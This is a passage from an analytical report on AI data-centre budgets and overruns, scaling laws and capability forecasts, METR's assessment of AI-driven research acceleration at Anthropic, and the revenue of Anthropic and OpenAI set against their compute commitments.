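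These totals often exclude power plants. Epoch AI, for example, models a typical one-gigawatt site as drawing all its electricity from the grid.

### Stargate's implied price

Stargate's $500 billion for 10 GW works out at $50 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI puts Abilene at $31.2 billion for 824 MW of IT power, or $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* and *Meta Hyperion* give the same rate for the Milam County site and Meta's Louisiana campus. The rates match because Epoch AI applies one cost per watt to every site, so its estimates can't show whether any site went over budget.

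The gap widens if Stargate's 10 GW is facility power. Abilene has about 1.2 GW of facility power, so its cost falls to $26 billion per gigawatt, roughly half Stargate's figure.

By September 2025, Stargate had plans for 7 GW and more than $400 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). That is at least $57 billion per gigawatt, and it leaves no more than $33 billion for each of the remaining three gigawatts if the project is to meet its targets of 10 GW and $500 billion. The partners probably set the dollar and power targets separately. Power plants, more expensive chips or later replacements could explain the difference from Epoch AI's estimates, but without a breakdown, $50 billion per gigawatt is a poor baseline for measuring overruns.

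### Abilene's two budgets

Building at Abilene appears to have become cheaper, judging by its announced budgets. In October 2024, the site's developer, Crusoe, announced a $3.4 billion joint venture for two buildings totalling 206 MW, or $16.5 billion per gigawatt (Crusoe, 2024). Seven months later, it announced a figure of $15 billion for eight buildings totalling 1.2 GW, or $12.5 billion per gigawatt (Crusoe, 2025). Neither budget appears to include Oracle's chips.

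The 206 MW in the first budget is IT power, but the 1.2 GW in the second is facility power. The eight buildings in the second budget have 824 MW of IT power, so that budget is $18.2 billion per gigawatt of IT power, about 10% more than the first. The plan became four times as large, and the cost per building rose from $1.7 billion to about $1.9 billion.

Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, has since told Stanford students that the company's data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. At that rate, Abilene would cost $15.8 billion if he meant IT power, which is 5% over the 2025 budget, or $23 billion if he meant facility power, which is 54% over. Both figures are estimates rather than Abilene's final cost, because he was describing Crusoe's sites in general.

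### Hyperion's fivefold increase

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has had four widely reported price tags.

| Date | Amount | Planned power | Amount per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $10 billion | Over 2 GW | Under $5 billion |
| October 2025 | $27 billion | About 2 GW | $13.5 billion |
| June 2026 | Over $200 billion | 5 GW | Over $40 billion |
| July 2026 | Over $50 billion | 5 GW | Over $10 billion |

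The first and last amounts, $10 billion and more than $50 billion, come from state announcements. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence Optimized* described a campus of 4 million square feet, and Tom's Hardware gives its original capacity as more than 2 GW. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes nearly 10 million square feet and 5 GW. The budget rose fivefold while floor area and power each rose about 2.5-fold, so the budget per square foot and per gigawatt roughly doubled, which the larger plan doesn't explain.

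All of that doubling happened in the first ten months, when the planned power barely changed. The $27 billion in Meta (2025) covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure. It is close to the $25 billion implied by Epoch AI's construction rate for the site's projected 2,064 MW. Per gigawatt, the original $10 billion budget was only about half the $9–11 billion that Cleanview gives for a typical "powered shell", a data centre without its chips. The original figure was probably too low or incomplete, but the announcement doesn't itemise it, so it is unclear how much of the increase was an overrun.

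Meta's $50 billion figure and the $200 billion in The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* probably describe the same campus without and with most of its computing hardware. The $200 billion is close to the $190 billion that a 5 GW site, including chips, would cost at Epoch AI's rate.

### Forecasts of capital spending

Analysts have underestimated the hyperscalers' capital spending three years in a row. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied growth of about 20% for the year, but actual growth exceeded 50% both times, according to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. That is an error of about −0.1 orders of magnitude each year. For 2026, the consensus for the five largest companies rose from about $480 billion in January to nearly $690 billion by May, according to the bond manager PIMCO. By autumn, analysts expected four companies alone to spend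 over $720 billion. By that estimate, the January figure was at least a third too low (−0.18 orders of magnitude).

The companies' own guidance was too low as well. Meta began 2024 expecting to spend $30–37 billion and spent about $39 billion. Spending exceeded guidance by more in 2025.

| Company | Guidance in early 2025 | Spent in 2025 | Guidance for 2026, by June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $100 billion | $131 billion | About $200 billion |
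| Alphabet | $75 billion | $91 billion | $180–190 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | $72 billion | $125–145 billion |

Together, the three companies spent about 24% more in 2025 than the midpoint of their guidance. A company can raise its guidance to buy more, so the extra spending isn't an overrun in the usual sense.

Capital spending figures also exclude much of what companies rent. PIMCO counts $822 billion of future lease commitments that hyperscalers have yet to recognise on their balance sheets. Meta will lease the Hyperion campus from a joint venture that is 80% owned by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl.

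### More capacity or higher prices

The 2026 consensus rose 44% between January and May, and the total doesn't separate more equipment from dearer equipment. Bernstein's cost shares allow a rough test. Memory makers receive 3–4% of the cost of a gigawatt. If the prices of memory, generators, transformers and backup power supplies all doubled, a gigawatt would cost about 19% more, and a budget 44% larger would still buy 21% more capacity. Memory alone would have to reach about 13 times its old price to absorb the whole increase. (Ordinary cloud servers, which are also in these budgets, may spend a larger share on memory.)

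A change of chip could explain more. The estimate of $47 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin is 34% higher than Bernstein's $35 billion, which would leave room for only 7% more gigawatts. But Vera Rubin chips do more computing per watt, so much of the added cost pays for extra compute.

Chip sales suggest that most of the planned growth in spending from 2025 to 2026 is for more compute. The compute in chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, so buyers need to spend about 1.7 times as much each year. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta expect to spend about 1.8 times as much in 2026 as they did in 2025. If the price-performance trend held in 2026, higher prices account for only a small part of the increase, though a direct price index for the equipment could overturn this estimate.

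### What on-site power costs and saves

Lochmiller's $19.2 billion per gigawatt is $8–10 billion more than a typical powered shell costs. Generating equipment alone doesn't explain a gap that large. Fortune (2026) reports that the utility Entergy planned three gas plants for Hyperion's first phase at a cost of $3 billion. Lockwood, who keeps a public list of AI data centres, puts the cost at $3.2 billion for 2.3 GW, or $1.4 billion per gigawatt.

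The premium may again come from comparing different types of power. If Lochmiller's figure is for IT power, it is equivalent to about $13 billion per gigawatt of facility power at Abilene's ratio. If the typical shell costs are for facility power, the premium is then $2–4 billion, much closer to the price of a power plant. Rushed construction may also explain some of the premium. An OpenAI engineer said that Crusoe's "fail and iterate" approach "has definitely not been cheap".

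The New Mexico site is a clearer case of higher power costs. State permits for its planned gas turbines stalled, so in April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less. Analysts estimate that the 2.45 GW of fuel cells cost about $8 billion, billions more than the turbines, according to the Chinese-language article *数据中心成本暴增！甲骨文又暴雷？* (李). *Oracle's New Mexico data center reportedly hits cost overruns* (Hess, 2026) also attributes the higher costs to local concerns about the site's energy needs. If the turbines would have cost the same per gigawatt as Entergy's plants, the switch added about $4.6 billion, or 7% of the $66 billion that a site with 2.2 GW of facility power costs at Epoch AI's rate.

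On-site power avoids the wait for a grid connection, which grew from two years to as much as seven in Northern Virginia, according to Cleanview. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. If the owner could sell that capacity for 30% more than it costs, the profit would be about $2.6 billion a year. An extra $3 billion for on-site power would then pay for itself if the site opened about 14 months sooner, and an extra $10 billion would if it opened almost four years sooner. Waiting costs far more if the chips have already arrived and are standing idle.

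On-site power doesn't guarantee an early opening. Lead times for the most efficient gas turbines have reached seven years, so Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines. Its first two Abilene buildings opened about 12 months after vertical construction began, but the next two ran late, and Amazon's grid-powered New Carlisle site reached a gigawatt before Abilene did. Abilene is only a partial test of on-site power, because its gas plant has a permit for 360 MW and its two grid substations can supply 1.2 GW.

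Google, a customer, also raised doubts about the cost and timetable of a Crusoe data-centre project in Wyoming, and Crusoe came under pressure to leave it, according to 杨 in *报道：Google疑虑致Crusoe被迫退出，怀俄明州AI数据中心项目并未终止*. A person familiar with Crusoe's business said its proposed budget was within the range potential customers would accept.

### Dearer sites and cheaper AI

A data centre's total cost can rise while its cost per unit of computing falls. This happens in Epoch AI's records even though they use a constant cost per gigawatt. The second row, from Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, is the site Microsoft took over next to Stargate's Abilene campus.

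| Site | Expected completion | H100-equivalents per GW of IT power | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | November 2026 | 1.2 million | $31,000 |
| Microsoft, Abilene | Late 2027 | 2.2 million | $17,000 |
| Stargate Milam County | Late 2028 | 2.9 million | $13,000 |
| Meta Hyperion | Late 2029 | 2.5 million | $15,000 |

Even if Milam County cost $47 billion per gigawatt instead of $38 billion, each H100-equivalent there would cost about $16,000, roughly half the price at Abilene. The figures for the later sites are projections that depend on chips that will arrive over the next three years.

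Better algorithms further lower the price of a given level of AI performance. At Epoch AI's rates for algorithms and chips, the cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about 4.5-fold a year (3 × 1.49). Prices for using models have fallen even faster on some tasks. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of matching a given benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark.

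Total spending on AI can rise while the cost of each task falls, because people can run more tasks. If the cost of a task falls 4.5-fold in a year and total spending on such tasks rises 1.8-fold, people must be running about eight times as many. Growth of that size is plausible, since Google's token count grew about 18-fold a year in the two years to May 2026, although some of that growth may come from harder tasks, which can use many more tokens. Cheaper AI is therefore not evidence that construction budgets will shrink, and data centres can cost $50 billion per gigawatt even as AI becomes cheaper to use.

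### What would settle the question

Hyperion's joint venture could provide the best test so far of whether data centres exceed their budgets. Its $27 billion budget has a stated scope and excludes servers, so chip prices won't affect the comparison. If it overran by as much as the average building project in Flyvbjerg's data, it would cost about $43 billion. For the test to work, Meta and Blue Owl would need to publish the first phase's final cost separately from the expansion to 5 GW and state how much IT power that phase delivers.

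For Abilene, Crusoe could publish the final cost of the eight buildings and list the gas plant's cost separately. Chips need a different comparison because buyers rarely order the same model for long. If one buyer published the price per rack, including memory, that it paid for the same servers in successive quarters, readers could separate inflation from the cost of moving to a better chip.

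## Whether more compute brings the projected capability

A data centre that opens on time and within budget supplies only computing power. Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do with it assume that more training compute makes a model better at predicting text, and that a better predictor can do more tasks. The evidence is much stronger for the first assumption than for the second.

### From compute to loss

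A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A scaling law relates the loss L to the training compute C:

L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

L0 is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find L0, a and b by fitting the curve to smaller training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−b).

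Suppose L0 is 1.7, b is 0.15 and the current model's loss is 2.0. The removable part of the loss is then 0.3, and ten times the compute cuts it to 0.3 × 10^(−0.15) ≈ 0.21.

| Compute | Removable loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.30 | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| 10× | 0.21 | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| 100× | 0.15 | 1.85 | 15.7% |
| 1,000× | 0.11 | 1.81 | 16.4% |

In this example, a tenfold increase in compute, which takes about 17 months at the current growth rate, lowers the total loss by only 4%. Each further tenfold increase lowers it by less than the one before.

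OpenAI used a curve of this form to predict GPT-4's loss before the model had finished training. According to its 2023 technical report, it fitted the curve to runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the trend in its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which models began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that its models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. Someone who had known in 2022 that the loss would reach 0.76 would still not have known that a model at that level could solve such problems.

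### From loss to tasks

Loss is easy to predict because it averages over a huge number of tokens, so irregularities cancel out. Success on a task is harder to predict because it usually requires many correct steps. If a task has 20 independent steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump on the task, and forecasters can extrapolate little from small models that almost always fail.

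Researchers disagree about how often task scores improve smoothly as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as the loss fell. Measuring the loss on a different text could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. However, some of the irregularity comes from limited data. One reading test showed no trend across models with similar losses, but a clearer trend across models with a wider range of losses.

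Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results by leaving out the loss and predicting accuracy from compute directly. Their formula is:

−ln(Q) = A·C^(−α)

Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and A and α differ for each benchmark. The formula was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of 2 percentage points across 12 benchmarks. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

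This is good evidence that a developer can predict its own next model, since Krajewski and colleagues used one training method throughout. It is weaker evidence about 2030, because a factor of 6.7 is about 14 months of growth in training compute, while a run of 10^29 FLOP would be about 100 times larger than GPT-6 Astra's. The study's largest run was also over 20,000 times smaller than GPT-6 Astra's.

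Other methods reduce the error further but need more information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the past accuracy and token-by-token losses of many models. The network's mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that most forecasting methods need either a family of models of different sizes or a benchmark on which models already score well above zero. Forecasters therefore have the least evidence about tasks that no model can do yet, which are the most important ones for long-range projections.

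Developers also improve a model after pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the accuracy that the best 2% of finished models reach at each level of pre-training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, that accuracy was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics. The researchers fitted curves to older models and checked them against newer ones. The curves held on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics newer models kept exceeding the accuracy previously reached with the same compute.

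That check tested predictions only about three months ahead each time. Including compute also improved them less than one might expect. The compute-based curve missed its intended coverage of new models by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

### GPT-4.5, Behemoth and DeepSeek

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used roughly 5 to 11 times as much training compute as GPT-4. In OpenAI's launch comparison, it scored 71% on the science test GPQA, against 54% for the older GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason, scored 80%. On a mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 37% and o3-mini scored 87%. The large training run improved results, but it disappointed because a cheaper method had improved them more. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July 2025.

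Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still in training. The next month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed its release because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Epoch AI estimates that Behemoth used about 2.5 times GPT-4's compute. Because Meta released only the smaller Llama 4 models, outsiders couldn't test whether Behemoth was worse than scaling laws predicted or merely worse than its competitors.

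The Chinese company DeepSeek had meanwhile released V3, in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate of its pre-training compute is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's V3 used less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute and a sixteenth of Behemoth's, yet it matched or beat GPT-4o on many benchmarks. A month after releasing V3, DeepSeek released R1, which added reinforcement learning to V3 and roughly equalled OpenAI's o1 in competition mathematics.

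DeepSeek-V3 should have surprised forecasters less than it did. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, then 21 months after GPT-4's release a developer should have needed about 6.8 times less compute to match it. DeepSeek used 6.4 times less, but V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend. Capability still depends on compute, because the same methods produce better models with more chips.

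Ranking models by compute alone works poorly in all these cases. It would have put GPT-4.5 first, then Behemoth, GPT-4 and V3. Compute is a better guide to capability when the models are of similar age and their developers use similar methods.

### Reinforcement learning and the results of 2026

Pre-training loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds to a model, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in a reply to OpenAI (Kaplan, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A forecast based on loss would have rated GPT-4o and o1 as equals. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures give both models a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5.

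Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared reasoning models with earlier ones on four measures. On three of them, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth, built from a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Within a few months, developers had used more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning and given them more compute when answering, so Epoch AI warns that the comparison can't show which change mattered most.

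Progress on new benchmarks has been very fast since then. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

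The size of the largest training run explains little of the rise from 1% to 79%, since it only doubled between Grok 4 in July 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into the later versions, but the adapted setup alone added 30 percentage points without further training. Developers also learn what a new benchmark requires once they can see it. The rise is real progress on a task that models recently couldn't do, but its speed doesn't carry over to other kinds of work.

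Models with similar benchmark scores can perform differently at work. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that none of the six models it tested on its own staff's tasks met the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A projection that correctly predicts a model's index score could still be wrong about how useful the model is to an employer.

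### How capability forecasts have scored

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for AI results over the following years. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked what probabilities they had given to the results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
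| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress. The four errors are related, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all four. The superforecasters also greatly underestimated spending on training runs, which may explain part of their error on capabilities.

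Forecasters did much better in a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Its 421 participants came mostly through the site's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The last column below shows the actual gain divided by the forecast gain, so a figure above 1 means progress was faster than expected.

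| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Actual ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

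The errors go in both directions, and the median ratio is 1.1, though participants underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. They did well partly because they had to look only a year ahead. Many could also see the scores of OpenAI's o3, which had just raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Participants who expected human-level AI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a good score on one-year questions doesn't show whose long-range forecast to trust.

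The scenario *AI 2027* made more demanding predictions, because it linked compute, benchmarks and research speed in a single story. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). A prediction scored 1 if events kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. Averaged by category, progress ran at 58–66% of the predicted pace.

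Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of them were about compute, which AI Futures Project judged to be mostly on pace. In the scenario's first year, compute arrived roughly as projected, but several of the capabilities came late. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario projected a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

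Other grades depend on the baseline. The length of coding tasks that AI models could complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace in the scenario's underlying model, but at 0.66 times the pace in the authors' published curve, which contained an error. The authors lowered their score for AI's help with research mainly because they had overestimated how much it was helping when the scenario began.

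At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period in which AI automates its own research would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for an expected slowdown in compute and hiring moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a much earlier forecast. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Earlier in the year, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

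A change that large in nine months shows that measuring the current pace does little to constrain a forecast if that pace can change. The main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

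METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI helping with research, although other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025.

The estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased models make that reading untenable.

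Outsiders can't check the most important step, which is identifying what caused the faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

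Few forecasters had expected an acceleration this large. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters gave a threefold acceleration a probability of about 20%, even assuming that AI systems had beaten people at month-long research projects. However, both groups were right to expect improvements after pre-training to speed up most, and to think a sharp acceleration in physical compute unlikely.

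### How much of the gain comes from compute

The simplest way to divide growth in effective compute between training compute and algorithms is to compare their growth rates. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, and algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold, or 0.48. Training compute would then account for about 59% of the growth. But the threefold rate comes from studies of pre-training and leaves out most of what reinforcement learning adds.

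Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much capability progress doesn't depend on better text prediction, using models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models that predict text equally well, capability scores still rise 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35–75%). Roughly half of recent progress in these models therefore doesn't depend on better text prediction. The other half comes from both larger training runs and better pre-training methods, so pre-training compute alone probably explains less than half of the progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading closed models.

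Forecasters who track only FLOP can also mistake hardware improvements for better algorithms. In Epoch AI's figures, capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, and the difference came from hardware features that FLOP doesn't measure, such as memory and the connections between chips. Reinforcement learning also benefits from these features, because a model has to generate many attempts during training.

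METR's result implies that software progress has sped up by much more than a factor of two. On the rates above, compute and algorithms together add 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. If training compute kept growing at the same rate, doubling that total would require algorithms to contribute 1.66 orders of magnitude a year, 3.5 times as much as before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a more cautious factor of 2 to 3.

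Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally, with progress proportional to the square root of each. If progress has sped up 2 to 3 times and only labour has contributed, labour must have sped up 4 to 9 times. Cotra's best guess is about 10 times, because new ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's randomised trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer when allowed to use AI.

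The need to square the factor disappears if Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had every reason to, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. Tadepalli's main model is:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes labour K times more productive and the company also raises research compute K-fold, progress rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Labour accounts for 55% of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's labour and 36% to extra research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but research compute remains a possibility.

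Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, without having seen Anthropic's allocation. In a shortage, Anthropic might not have been able to buy enough. Its total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, but growth at a constant rate can explain only steady progress. To cause an acceleration, research compute would have had to grow faster than before, and Anthropic hasn't published figures on whether it did.

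The two percentages may also measure different things. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made more experiments worth running, the acceleration wouldn't have happened without AI, which would be consistent with METR's 80%, or without the chips, which would be consistent with Tadepalli's division. The dependence on chips matters more for compute projections, because late data centres would then slow algorithmic progress too.

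Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that some algorithms may work only at larger scale, so researchers might stop finding them if training runs stopped growing. Neither estimate captures this possibility. Davidson takes METR's result as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later.

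### An experiment to separate the causes

A company could separate the effects of compute, algorithms and data by training eight models, one for each combination of 2024 or 2026 algorithms, 2024 or 2026 training data, and 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. Each model would get the same amount of reinforcement learning and the same compute for answering questions, and would take the same unpublished tests.

Comparing models that differ in only one respect would show the effect of that difference. If the 2026 algorithms had a bigger advantage at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^24, part of their benefit would depend on scale, and that part could not be credited to algorithms or compute alone. The eight runs would take 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total. On H100s running at 30% of their 16-bit peak and rented at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, they would cost $60–120 million, about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure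 in the third quarter of 2026.

Measuring how much AI contributes to research requires a trial with people. An AI company would randomly assign comparable research projects to teams using its newest AI or a model from a year earlier, and give half the teams in each group twice the usual compute for experiments. After two months, it would test how much training compute each team's improvements saved. With few teams and widely varying results, the trial would probably have to run several times. If the newest AI helped nearly as much with ordinary compute as with double, a chip shortage would do little to slow software progress. But if it helped only the teams with double compute, forecasts of AI research speed would depend on data centres opening on time.

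## Whether revenue will cover the commitments

Companies can recover the cost of data centres from more capable models only if customers spend enough on those models. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI's figures come from investor documents and people who know its finances.

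| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue | $4.8 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic adjusted operating margin | | 19% | 15% |
| OpenAI revenue | About $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| OpenAI adjusted operating margin | | −150% | −109% |

### Results against forecasts

AI revenue fell behind Aschenbrenner's forecast in 2025, but in 2026 it has grown faster than Anthropic expected. In summer 2025 the company reportedly told investors not to expect a full year of profit before 2028. For the second quarter of 2026 it projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The results were $11.6 billion and $974 million. That forecast was made only one quarter ahead, so it was an easy test. The speed of the change is clearer from a comparison with 2025, when Anthropic's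 "optimistic" revenue projection for the whole year, as recorded by Epoch AI, was $4.5 billion.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic blames the loss mainly on compute rented at short notice, which costs far more than compute under its multi-year contracts. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) puts the short-term bill at about $5 billion. That is roughly half of the almost $10 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter.

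But the quarter's costs also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Its price cuts and discounts, which took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, may be a better warning sign than the loss, and competition could force more of them.

OpenAI's growth rate instead rose, from 18% in the second quarter to almost 50% in the third. Dina attributes the recovery to new models, large price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). The adjusted operating loss still rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The latter figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), so the loss including that pay was about $13.5 billion.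 Each company's growth rate changed about threefold between quarters, so one quarter's growth is a poor basis for a forecast.

Even current revenue is easy to get wrong. In October, OpenAI's annualized revenue turned out to be $50 billion, about $20 billion less than earlier reports said (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The $50 billion is the rate at the end of September, while multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion.

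The two companies also count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, while OpenAI records some such sales as revenue of $80. The profit is the same, but Anthropic's commitments look smaller relative to its revenue than they would under OpenAI's method.

### OpenAI's compute targets

At the end of 2025, OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on compute. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised this target to $750 billion in July. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports a figure of $856 billion from a presentation that same month. The two July figures may differ in what they include.

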